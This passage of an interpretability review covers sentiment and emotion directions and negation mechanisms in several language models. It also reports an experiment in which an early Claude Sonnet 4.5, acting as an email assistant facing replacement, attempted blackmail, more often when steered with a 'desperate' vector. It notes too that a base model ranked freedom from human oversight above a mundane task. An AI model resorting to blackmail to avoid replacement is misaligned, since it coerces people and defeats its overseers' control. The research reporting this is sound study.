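They repeated this with 27 examples, comparing the value at the negated word after layer 1 and after layer 10. The value changed sign in all 27 examples with the logistic regression direction, in 26 with the DAS or k-means direction, in 24 with the mean-difference direction, and in 21 with the PCA direction.

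Adding a fixed amount for each negation could not produce this result, because "fail" and "like" moved in opposite directions. However, all 27 examples contain a negation, and the comparison is between early and late layers. If the late layers happened to encode sentiment with the opposite sign along this direction, every word would flip, including "fail" in "You always fail". The experiment needed sentences like that one, without a negation, as a control.

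Neuron 1605 in layer 3 of GPT-2 small activates on "hesitate" in "I would not hesitate", and its output lies unusually close to the sentiment direction. As a control for this neuron, Tigges and colleagues compared the phrase with "I would always hesitate" and found an earlier attention head that attends from "hesitate" to "not" but not to "always". They present this neuron and a few similar ones as anecdotes, but the example links a single neuron to the sentiment direction.

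Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, studied the same small model on a larger scale, with 8,000 sentence pairs and no fine-tuning. Swapping sentiment words had the strongest effect in layers 0 to 3. Simple negation, sarcasm and several other kinds of context had the strongest effect in layer 11, the last layer. Hatua concludes that the model combines words with their context late. But the measurement favours that conclusion, because Hatua judged each patch with a probe on the final layer. A patch in layer 11 changes the probe's input almost directly, whereas later layers can weaken or undo an earlier patch. The result is therefore compatible with words such as "fail" changing sign well before the last layer.

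### What a fitted direction can exploit

The gap between DAS and the other methods on SST needs an explanation. DAS may simply find the direction the model uses more accurately. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a less welcome possibility. Suppose that the fitted direction is $v = (d + m)/\sqrt{2}$, where $d$ and $m$ are perpendicular and have length one. Activations along $d$ vary with sentiment but have no effect on the output. Activations along $m$ hardly vary in normal text but would have a strong effect if something moved them. If two inputs differ by $\delta$ along $d$ and by nothing along $m$, patching changes the activation by

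$$\left(v^\top (h' - h)\right) v = \frac{\delta}{2}(d + m)$$

The patch has moved the activation by $\delta/2$ along $m$, although the two inputs did not differ in that direction. This changes the output, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the model was already using $v$. A method that searches for the largest effect could easily find a direction like $v$.

This is possible in the 2.8B Pythia model, where the DAS direction has a cosine of 0.861 with the mean difference, so about 26% of its squared length points elsewhere. Fitting two or three dimensions instead of one lowered the share of SST flips from 53.5% to 49.0% and 39.4% respectively, which suggests that DAS can overfit the template. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge both dangers and report the simpler methods as a check. One dimension also works on real reviews, which is evidence against pure overfitting, and the test that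 replaced whole comma activations doesn't depend on a fitted direction.

The choice of texts also limits the results. In the template, the adjective and verb always agree in sentiment, so no review is mixed. SST and IMDB are more varied, but they are also film reviews, and the experiment on party stories tested whole activations, not the sentiment direction. The main causal results therefore show only that the direction matters for judging films. They also exclude reviews that the model misclassified, so the 76% applies only to reviews it already classified correctly.

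### Later tests, mostly on assistants

Several later groups looked for sentiment in newer models, nearly all of which had post-training. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) trained probes at every layer of instruction-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Using only the last token, the best probes told positive from negative reviews with about 90% accuracy in the middle layers. Patching also worked best in the middle layers of Pythia.

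Where sentiment appears in the model depends partly on how one reads its activations. When Di Palma and colleagues instead combined the mean, maximum and minimum over all tokens, a probe at layer 3 of the 8B model reached 96.05% on SST, slightly above the best result from layer 14. Using only the last token was often a poor choice. On IMDB, the best last-token probe for this model scored 92.7%, while the best probe on the combined values scored 95.8%. Pooling over tokens should help in this way if sentiment collects at commas and full stops throughout a review, but Di Palma and colleagues did not test that explanation.

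They also tested probes for six emotions, and the best one for the 8B model used layer 0. The model has combined little information across words by that layer, so the probe may mostly detect emotional vocabulary.

Their one comparison with a base model is the most relevant to next-token prediction. For Llama 3.2 1B, the best probes scored 93.1% on SST and 94.5% on IMDB with the base version, and 94.5% and 94.0% with the instruction-tuned version, so instruction tuning made little difference to probe accuracy. When asked directly, the instruction-tuned version classified only 72.1% of the SST sentences correctly, far fewer than the best probe.

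Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, show that a single direction does not fully capture how language models represent sentiment. They had GPT-4o write a good and a bad outcome for each of 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time, in four tones and for four audiences. In instruction-tuned Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, they subtracted the activations for the bad version from those for the good one.

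Averaged over many events, these differences pointed in almost the same direction whatever the tone or audience, with median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975, but this shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of the difference between a single pair of texts. Much of the rest must come from the particular words and events, but part of it depended systematically on tone and audience. Steering Llama along the tone-dependent part, after removing the shared sentiment direction, gave the intended tone in 92.8% of comparisons and kept the right sentiment in 150 of 152 outputs.

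The random controls also need correcting, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions usually contains very little of the activation, so removing it disturbs the model less than removing a direction with high variance. Khan, Ather and colleagues measured this in two small instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026). When they removed a seven-dimensional space spanned by directions for eight emotions, accuracy on tweets fell by 9.3 and 9.7 points, compared with less than 1 point for random spaces of the same dimension. But in the smaller model, the emotion space held 4.66% of the activation's squared length, while the random spaces held only 0.77%. When they removed just enough of the emotion space to match the random disturbance, the extra loss relative to the random spaces shrank to 2.4 and 1.1 points. On SST, it was about 0.6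 points in both models and not statistically significant.

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports a much larger effect. Removing a positive–negative axis lowered the SST accuracy of three models, including the post-trained Qwen3-8B, by 5 to 37 points, while removing random directions of equal length lowered it by at most 0.88. Matching the length does not solve the problem that Khan and colleagues found, because removing a direction has the same effect however long the vector is. The random control for Pythia has the same weakness. The drop from 100% to 62% is large, but nobody knows how much of it an equally large disturbance elsewhere in the residual stream would also cause.

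## Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A sentiment direction can't be used to distinguish annoyance from fear or grief, since all three are negative. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for these finer distinctions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company's AI assistant. This model has had post-training, but a few of their tests also cover the base model it was made from.

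### 171 vectors from model-written stories

Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 emotion words, including "happy", "sad", "brooding" and "smug". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. This produced 205,200 stories. They instructed the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances. In one story about nervousness, a player with sweaty palms paces outside a coach's office.

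They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over all tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. If $\bar h_e$ is the average over all stories for emotion $e$, its vector is

$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171} \bar h_k$$

These raw vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model and found the leading principal components of the activations, enough to explain 50% of their variance. They then removed the part of each emotion vector that lies along those components:

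$$\tilde v_e = v_e - UU^\top v_e$$

where the columns of $U$ are the neutral components. In Claude, this reduced token-to-token noise but didn't change the qualitative findings. It can matter much more in other models. Khan and colleagues used the same step in two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models and found that a single component explained over 99% of the neutral variance at the layers they studied. In the smaller model, the step raised the vectors' average score for telling emotions apart from 0.616 to 0.883, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

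The story design controls for topic, because every topic appears with all 171 emotions, but not for the events within a story. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) objects that the method cannot separate representations of emotions from representations of the situations that go along with them. The story prompt supports this objection, since it calls for the emotion to come through in the "situational context". In one "desperate" story, for example, the rent cheque has bounced and the phone no longer works. The "desperate" vector might therefore represent running out of options, whether or not anyone feels desperate. It would still be sensitive to emotion, but its name may be misleading. To separate emotion from situation, researchers would need stories in which people react differently to identical circumstances.

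### Changing only the dose

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary by writing prompts in which only a number changes. In one, a user reports taking some amount of the painkiller Tylenol for back pain. In another, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for help getting more. They traced this second prompt through the model's layers. At the digit that differs, early layers showed no clear difference between the two versions. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous 8,000 mg dose, and the gap was largest at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply.

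Neither digit has an emotional tone of its own, so the model must have combined the digit with the rest of the prompt. The vector may track the danger or the worried tone of the coming reply. It wasn't tracking the user's mood, which is cheerful in both versions.

Another experiment supports the second reading. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's mood differs from the one expected in the reply. In one, an enthusiastic user has put a retirement fund into a new cryptocurrency. Vector activations at the end of the user's message correlated at 0.59 with those in the reply, while activations at the colon correlated at 0.87. A model that predicts upcoming text should show this pattern, because the next speaker's emotion helps it predict the next words. However, post-training may well have strengthened the response to signs of an overdose, since developers train assistants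 to handle such messages carefully.

### Valence, arousal and plain embeddings

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to agitated. Fear and sadness are both low in valence, but fear is higher in arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the 171 vectors and compared the result with people's ratings of 45 of the words. The first component, which explained about 26% of the variance, correlated with rated valence at $r = 0.81$. The second explained about 15% and correlated with rated arousal at $r = 0.66$.

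The researchers did not find this match with human psychology particularly surprising and treated it as a sanity check. They expected that a simple embeddings model, which gives each text a vector according to its meaning, might show similar structure when applied to their stories or even to the emotion words alone.

Hollowell (2026) tested a version of that expectation in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. The study used the same method with 205,200 new stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but extracted the vectors from Gemma 2 27B, a base model. It then repeated the procedure with only Gemma's static token embeddings, the fixed vectors the network looks up for each token before any layer runs.

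| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (post-trained) | Gemma 2 27B (base), layer 31 of 46 | Gemma's embeddings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component and valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Second component and arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

Much of the valence structure is already in the embeddings, where the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.960, compared with 0.987 at layer 31. Since the stories don't name their emotions, this similarity must come from other vocabulary, presumably words like "trembling" and "heart". So a clear arrangement of emotion vectors is weak evidence that a model infers anything from context. Arousal is more likely than valence to be computed by the layers, because the embeddings hardly show it.

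Hollowell did not count the close agreement on arousal as a replication, though, because it appears only in the later layers and only with the full list of emotions. When the analysis used random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. The gap between Claude's 0.81 and Gemma's 0.72 for valence isn't informative either, because with only 45 words, the 95% interval for Gemma's figure runs from 0.54 to 0.85, which includes Claude's.

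The 171 emotion words also yielded fewer than 171 distinct detectors in Gemma. Hollowell ran the vectors over 47,274 ordinary documents and took the 20 passages that most strongly activated each one. The vectors for "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages. Across 16 fear-related vectors, the 320 top passages had only 72 distinct peak tokens.

About 51.5% of the peaks fell on uninformative tokens (numbers, punctuation, spaces or function words such as "the"). Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, 66.0% of the time, so this doesn't show that emotion collects at punctuation the way sentiment does in GPT-2 and Pythia. The passages around the peaks generally had the right emotional content. The vectors therefore seem more useful for finding emotional passages than for identifying which word carries the emotion.

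This is the most direct evidence here about next-token prediction, since both the vectors and the activations come from a base model. But Claude wrote the stories, so the results concern emotion as Claude writes it. Hollowell also did not steer or ablate anything, so the results don't show that Gemma uses the vectors.

### Steering stated preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues intervened on Claude. They offered it 64 activities in pairs labelled "A" and "B", and took the label with the higher logit as its preference. From all 4,032 ordered pairs, they computed an Elo score for each activity, as is done for chess players from their wins and losses. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher ($r = 0.71$),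 while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower ($r = -0.74$).

The researchers then added an emotion vector to the descriptions of half the activities and repeated the comparisons. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, an activity previously chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time after a gain of 212 points and about 15% of the time after a loss of 303. Across 35 vectors, the more positively a vector had correlated with preference before steering, the more it raised scores when added ($r = 0.85$). General damage to the model can't easily explain this, because it would not raise scores for some vectors and lower them for others.

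The steering was strong, however. Each vector was half the average length of the activations the researchers added it to. In a separate demonstration at the same strength, they steered with "blissful" while asking the model to describe defrauding elderly people. It wrote about brightening someone's day and did not mention fraud. At a strength of 0.3 instead of 0.5, it still mentioned fraud but called it "delightful and heartwarming". So part of the change in Elo may occur because the altered tokens no longer identify the activity.

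The preference results are also weak evidence about individual emotions. How well a vector predicted preference depended largely on how pleasant the emotion is ($r = 0.76$ with a language model's valence ratings), so a single valence direction might have produced much of the effect.

When Sofroniew and colleagues used 12 emotion vectors to steer the model on the prompt "He feels", each vector made its own emotion word more likely and the others less likely. In another test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it attempted blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of only 0.05 raised this to 72%, and subtracting it lowered it to 0%. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail, so valence alone doesn't explain the result.

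### Removing emotion directions from Qwen

Steering shows that a vector can change the output, but the model might not normally use that vector. Removing the vector is a more direct test of whether it does. For their removal test on the two post-trained Qwen models, Khan and colleagues used labelled comments to derive directions for eight emotions, such as joy, gratitude and fear.

A probe given only a text's eight emotion scores classified tweets as positive or negative with 88.66% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.70% in the larger one. Probes on the full activation reached 91.70% and 93.46%, while probes on random directions reached 53 to 54%. The eight scores thus contain most of the sentiment information that a linear probe can find.

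Removal had a much smaller effect. As described in the previous section, it lowered accuracy on tweets by only 2.39 and 1.10 points more than matched random removal did, with no significant extra loss on SST. The tweet result for the larger model is borderline, since it was significant under one correction for multiple comparisons but not under another.

The small losses in the matched test may understate how much the models use these directions, because the test removed only part of the emotion component. The size of the disturbance grows with the square of the fraction removed, so the average figures imply that the test removed about 41% of the component in the smaller model and 21% in the larger one. The true importance of the directions could be anywhere between these small losses and the drop of more than 9 points after complete removal.

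The effect may not come from emotion specifically, either. Between 41 and 67% of the squared length of a separately fitted sentiment direction lay within the space spanned by the emotion directions. Removing the emotion directions therefore also removes much of the sentiment signal, so Khan and colleagues say they have not established a "uniquely emotional mechanism".

### "Not feeling" an emotion, and lasting moods

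Sofroniew and colleagues also tested negation, as the GPT-2 sentiment experiments did, by comparing users who say they are feeling an emotion with users who say they are not. At the emotion word, early layers activated the matching vector about equally in both cases. In late layers, the activation stayed strongly positive for "feeling" but dropped to near zero for "not feeling". At the colon before the reply, the difference appeared only in later layers.

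This comparison includes a matching sentence without the negation, which the GPT-2 test lacked, so a general change between early and late layers can't explain the result. The value here is near zero, whereas the sentiment value in GPT-2 changed sign. A value near zero makes sense for a specific emotion, since someone who is not angry need not feel the opposite. The researchers only measured activations in this experiment, so it doesn't identify which parts of the model combine "not" with the emotion word.

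Sofroniew and colleagues built a second set of vectors from dialogues in which a speaker hides one emotion by expressing another. The "anger" vector from this set activated on phrases such as "I am not angry" when the speaker had reason to be angry. These vectors had little similarity to the story vectors, and steering with them typically made a character deny the emotion. The model apparently represents an unexpressed emotion differently from an expressed one.

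The story vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant at each point in the text. People's emotions usually last longer, so someone who has had terrible news remains sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers therefore looked for a separate representation that stays active throughout a character's speech.

The researchers generated dialogues in which an opening description states how a speaker feels, and the speaker then expresses the emotion, hides it or talks about something else. They trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions the speaker felt. On held-out dialogues it was right between 38.6% and 82.6% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 6.7% by chance. But when they applied it to ordinary documents, its activations were very low, and its highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that the classifier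 had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. The opening description also names the emotion, so attention could have carried that label forward.

Claude could still have a lasting emotional state despite this failure, because a linear probe might miss a nonlinear one. Or the model may work without one, because attention heads can retrieve an earlier emotion whenever it becomes relevant. In one test, when a text mentioned a person again, the vector for that person's emotion became active again in later layers.

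### What the base model already has

Sofroniew and colleagues believe that the emotion representations come largely from pretraining, the next-token-prediction stage. They argue that a model can't predict what people will say or do without some representation of their emotions, since a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. They add that the vectors are not specific to the assistant, because dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave much the same vectors as dialogues between "Human" and "Assistant". This explanation of why pretraining would produce such vectors is plausible, but it leaves open whether later training changed them.

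To measure what post-training changed, they gave the base model and the finished assistant the same prompts and compared the emotion vectors' activations just before the reply. The two models' activations had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. The changes from one model to the other were very similar for the two kinds of prompt ($r = 0.90$), so post-training seems to have shifted the emotional profile in a consistent way. These are some of the average cosine similarities between vector and activation:

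| Vector | Base model | After post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic | 0.035 | 0.050 | +0.015 |
| Brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 | +0.040 |
| Gloomy | 0.002 | 0.033 | +0.031 |
| Angry | −0.017 | −0.016 | +0.001 |
| Happy | 0.011 | −0.006 | −0.018 |
| Playful | −0.002 | −0.030 | −0.028 |
| Spiteful | −0.006 | −0.036 | −0.030 |

"Empathetic" had the highest value of all 171 vectors in both models, so the base model already associated an assistant's reply with empathy. Post-training raised the values for quiet, sombre emotions such as "brooding" and lowered those for expressive ones, whether pleasant ("playful") or unpleasant ("spiteful"). The changes were larger in later layers.

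The base model also showed a similar link between emotion and preference. Steering with each vector shifted the model's choices in line with that vector's earlier correlation with preference ($r = 0.87$, compared with 0.85 in the assistant). This is the study's strongest evidence about next-token prediction, because it shows the vectors can affect the output of a model that has had no post-training.

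The two models disagreed mainly about activities that are harmful or conflict with the developer's aims. The base model rated being free from human oversight above formatting data into tables (1619 against 1323), while the assistant rated it far below (620 against 1374). The description of being free from human oversight activated the "hostile" vector almost equally in both models, at 0.012 and 0.011, and the "blissful" vector only slightly less in the assistant. Post-training therefore seems to have changed this preference mostly through something other than these two vectors.

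An important weakness of all these comparisons is that the vectors came from the post-trained model. Sofroniew and colleagues assumed that the directions had the same meaning in the base model instead of extracting new ones from it. If post-training rotated a direction, the base model's activations would line up less well with the post-trained vector, and its values would be closer to zero. That could explain part of the change for "gloomy" or "playful", but less easily the change for "happy", which switched sign. The steering result shows that the vectors affect the base model, but not that they are the best description of how it represents emotion.

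The Gemma replication fills part of this gap, since its vectors were extracted directly from a base model. It can't show what post-training did to Claude, because Gemma comes from another developer and has different training data. Showing that would require vectors extracted separately from the base and post-trained versions of the same model. Neither study can show when emotion directions form, because that requires checkpoints from during training.

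The training data for Claude's base model evidently included text about AI assistants, possibly a good deal of it, because the model generated a description of itself as an "AI assistant created by Anthropic" when asked about being replaced. Its association between assistants and empathy could come from that text. Next-token prediction would still have produced the association, but from examples of how assistants talk rather than from human writing in general.

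### The dispute over "functional emotions"

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has *functional emotions*, meaning that it behaves in ways modelled on a person under the influence of an emotion, and that internal representations of emotion concepts cause this behaviour. They state that this does not imply "any subjective experience of emotions", and that their work does not address whether a language model could have such experience.

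In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object to the word "functional". They don't think an emotion requires a body, facial expressions or conscious feeling. In their view, its two main functions are to interpret a situation in light of what matters to the individual and then to reorganise how the individual processes information. Fear, for example, narrows attention to the threat, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to flee, and these changes last as long as the episode.

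They find mixed evidence for the first function. Claude responds to the emotional significance of a situation, as the Tylenol prompts illustrate. But brain studies have found that the same emotion goes with different patterns of activity in different people and situations, whereas Claude seems to have one consistent vector for each emotion. They think this looks more like knowing what the word "fear" means than like feeling fear.

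This part of the objection relies too heavily on the vectors' consistency. Each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, and an average gives a single vector however much the stories differ. The method therefore can't show whether Claude's activations vary less across instances of fear than a human brain's.

Goldenberg and Gross's second point is stronger. The Claude experiments mostly measured what the model wrote or chose, and a vector can change the next word without reorganising attention or motivation. They go further and say that no such reorganisation occurs, because each pass through the network has a fixed computational structure. That doesn't follow, because which tokens each attention head attends to still depends on the residual stream. Adding a "terrified" vector could in principle make later heads attend more to signs of danger. Researchers could test this by steering with the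 vector and measuring whether attention narrows, and whether the change persists over many tokens after the steering stops.

The failure to find a lasting emotional state gives some support to Goldenberg and Gross, who expect emotions to persist through an episode. Sofroniew and colleagues had already suggested that persistence may be the wrong criterion for a system that can look up earlier text at any time. The two groups are closer on what the vectors represent. Goldenberg and Gross call them "abstract semantic representations of emotional concepts", and Sofroniew and colleagues describe them in nearly the same way.

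## How Llama and Mistral process the word not

In the sentiment and emotion experiments, "not" mattered because it changed the tone of a text. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied its logical effect, which is to exclude whatever it applies to. They tested six base models with roughly 7 billion parameters each and looked inside two of them, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They chose base models so that any mechanism they found would come from pretraining rather than instruction tuning.

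### Why "not" can't just add its own associations

Language models recall many facts by addition. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the word "Colosseum" raises the logits of words connected with Italy, and "country" raises the logits of country names. "Italy" ends up with the highest logit because both words raise it. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes several mechanisms of this kind, each too weak to produce the answer alone.

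Negation doesn't work this way because the effect of "not" has to depend on the word it applies to. "Not" has to raise "dog" relative to "frog" in "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", but lower it in "An animal that is not a mammal is a". For the same reason, adding a fixed amount for "not" can't get both "not good" and "not bad" right.

Zhou and colleagues consider two ways in which a model could do this when it completes "An animal that is not an amphibian is a":

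- **Suppression.** The model raises the logits of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians, such as "frog". "Dog" wins because the amphibians have dropped out.
- **Construction.** The model builds a representation of "not an amphibian", perhaps something close to "mammal", and this representation raises the logit of "dog".

Only construction requires the model to represent "not an amphibian" as a concept of its own.

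Earlier work on other tasks gave some reason to expect suppression. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes attention heads in GPT-2, a family of base models, that lower the logits of tokens the model is already predicting. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) found that when models list several correct answers, such as the cities of a country, they first promote all the answers and then suppress the ones they have already given. A model could exclude amphibians in a similar way.

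### The right shift and the wrong answer

Zhou and colleagues wrote 81 factual questions by hand and used GPT-4 to expand the set to 162, with subjects including animals, sports, cities and operating systems. They put each question into four templates, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contains "not" and the other contains "indeed", as in "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a". Each pair has two fixed answers, in this example "frog" for the positive prompt and "dog" for the negated one.

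Let $y_+$ be the answer to the positive prompt $P_+$, and $y_-$ the answer to the negated prompt $P_-$. The measures depend on the difference between their logits at the end of a prompt $P$:

$$\Delta(P) = z_P(y_-) - z_P(y_+)$$

Accuracy on negated prompts is the share of pairs with $\Delta(P_-) > 0$, and accuracy on positive prompts is the share with $\Delta(P_+) < 0$. Sensitivity is the share with $\Delta(P_-) > \Delta(P_+)$, which means that "not" shifted the logits in the right direction, even if the shift was too small to make the answer correct. For example, if adding "not" raises $\Delta$ from −6 to −2, "frog" goes from about 400 times as likely as "dog" to about 7 times as likely. This pair counts toward sensitivity, but the model's answer to the negated prompt is still wrong.

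The last two columns of the table show what happened when the researchers disabled late attention heads, an experiment described below.

| Base model | Accuracy, positive | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated, late heads disabled | Disabled from layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
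| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |

Llama often changes its answer in response to "not", so its accuracy of 50.5% on the negated prompts isn't the result of guessing. If it ignored the difference between "indeed" and "not", it would choose the same word in both prompts and get only 4.8% of the negated prompts right. It must therefore have switched from the positive answer to the negated one in at least 45.7% of pairs.

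The high sensitivity figures are weaker evidence that the models process negation than they seem. If "not" simply made a model less confident about its usual answer, the lead of "frog" over "dog" would shrink in most pairs, and the model would count as sensitive without having processed the negation. Zhou and colleagues checked their choice of answers by substituting random pairs of tokens, 500 times for each model. The real answers shifted significantly more on average ($p < 0.002$). This rules out chance, but a general loss of confidence could produce the same result, because random pairs have no such lead to shrink. Testing whether a model processes the negation requires examining what happens inside it.

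The results don't depend much on the particular answer words. When the researchers averaged the logits of several correct and several incorrect answers, accuracy on negated prompts was between 52.8% and 64.2%, and sensitivity was at least 97.1%.

### Late heads that promote "frog"

The models sometimes complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Zhou and colleagues suspected that attention heads in the later layers cause such errors, and tested this by disabling them.

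Transformer heads that have no information to move tend to attend to the first token, which carries no meaningful information. In these six models, the last token of a prompt already gives 64 to 80% of its attention to the first token and to itself. The researchers therefore restricted heads to these two positions, so they could no longer bring in information from "not" or "amphibian". This should disturb the network less than setting the heads' output to zero. They disabled all the heads in this way from a chosen layer to the top of the network, and varied the starting layer.

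Zhou and colleagues got the best results from Llama by disabling every head from layer 17 onwards, which raised its accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. All the other models improved too. Disabling heads from the best starting layer onwards left accuracy on positive prompts almost normal, so the middle of the network already has the information it needs about amphibians. The later heads mainly strengthen the positive answer, even when the prompt excludes it. Zhou and colleagues call them shortcut heads and suggest that they follow simple associations, such as between "amphibian" and "frog".

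The 67.8% accuracy is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best starting layer using the same prompts on which they report results. That can't explain the whole 17-point gain, because the standard error of Llama's accuracy is about 4 points even if we count only the 162 distinct questions as independent. General damage to the network is also an unlikely explanation, since it would normally lower accuracy. But Llama still got almost a third of the negated prompts wrong, so the late heads are only part of the problem.

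These shortcuts also came from next-token prediction, since none of the models had any later training. In OLMo 2 they seem to form early in pretraining.

### From "not" to "dog"

The correct signal starts with attention heads that move information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". To detect this, Zhou and colleagues used PCA to reduce the activations at that position in every prompt to two dimensions, then looked for a direction that separated the negated prompts from the positive ones. By layer 4, this direction separated held-out prompts almost perfectly.

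This shows only that the information has reached this point, since the prompts in a pair differ in just that word. The researchers think it plausible that the activation there is the sum of a vector for "not" and a vector for "amphibian", which later layers would still have to combine.

Next, around layer 14, attention heads move information to the final "a", the position at which the model predicts the next word. The researchers disabled the attention heads there, a few neighbouring layers at a time, and separately replaced the heads' output with the output from the matching "indeed" prompt. Both interventions lowered accuracy on negated prompts most around layer 14. Disabling heads around layer 17 raised accuracy, as one would expect if these are shortcut heads, and disabling much later heads made little difference. Mistral showed a similar pattern.

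In Llama, MLPs in roughly layers 17 to 25 then raise the logits of specific answers. The researchers found them by comparing how much each component favoured the correct answer in the two prompts:

$$s(m) = d^\top\left(m(P_-) - m(P_+)\right), \qquad d = w_{y_-} - w_{y_+}$$

Here $m(P)$ is the component's output on prompt $P$ after the model's final normalisation, and $w_v$ is the vector the model uses to compute the logit of token $v$. A high score means the component pushes towards "dog" and away from "frog" more strongly when the prompt contains "not".

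Zhou and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break down the outputs of these MLPs and see what they contribute. They inspected roughly 1,000 features, about 50 for each of 20 prompts, and found only 13 that were interpretable, from 8 of the prompts. One promoted "metal" and "silver" when the prompt asked for materials that are not gases, and another promoted "Windows" and ".exe" for operating systems that are not open source. In the remaining cases, the features had no clear meaning or the autoencoder's reconstruction error accounted for the effect.

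None of the reported example features responds to "not" in general. A feature that promotes "Windows", for instance, probably does so in many texts without a negation. The negation seems to determine which of these ordinary features become active, but the evidence for this is weak because so few cases are interpretable.

### Does Llama build "not Y" or suppress Y?

Both hypotheses predict that heads around layer 14 matter, so disabling those heads can't show which hypothesis is right. Zhou and colleagues therefore used the logit lens to examine the heads' output at the final position. This method applies the model's own output step to an intermediate vector to show which tokens' scores the vector raises or lowers most.

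In three examples that fit construction, the attention output raised "solid" for "not gas", "inland" for "not located near the ocean", and "America" for "not in Asia". In one that fits suppression, it lowered "Europeans" and "europe" when the excluded concept was Europe.

To count such cases, the researchers had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, examine the ten most strongly raised tokens from each of layers 10 to 18. It found at least one token related to "not Y" in over 80% of the examples. When given the most strongly lowered tokens instead, it found at least one related to Y in over 30%. Both counts peaked at layer 14. The researchers concluded that the models use both mechanisms and that construction contributes more.

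However, construction can pass this test more easily than suppression. "Not in Asia" covers most of the world, so if the attention output only promoted place names in general, a list of ten would very likely include one outside Asia. A match for suppression has to involve Asia itself. The annotator also had up to 90 tokens per example in which to find a match. The researchers could have measured the rate of accidental matches by giving the annotator the "indeed" prompts, or by pairing each list with the wrong concept. Without such a control, we can't tell from the 80% and 30% figures how much more common construction is. The individual examples are more persuasive, because "solid" and "inland" are opposites of the excluded concepts, and a general list of materials or cities would not obviously include them.

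The logit lens can also miss suppression. A head that normally raises "frog" could respond to "not" by attending less to "amphibian". It would then raise "frog" less, but "frog" would not appear among the tokens it lowers. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found this kind of suppression in instruction-tuned models. For example, one head in Gemma 3 12B normally gives 36.3% of its attention to words such as "Spain" in "What is the capital of Spain?". This fell to 8.6% when the question became "What is not the capital of Spain?" and the model changed its answer.

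Yoon and colleagues also found MLP neurons that promote an alternative answer. They selected 256 of the 353,280 neurons in the later layers of Gemma 3 12B and, in negated prompts, reset them to the values they had without the negation. This undid 24.7% of the negation's effect on the model's preference between the original answer and the alternative. Resetting random neurons from the same layers undid only 0.1%. This is good evidence that individual neurons take part in negation, but the model had been post-trained, so we don't know whether these neurons formed during next-token prediction.

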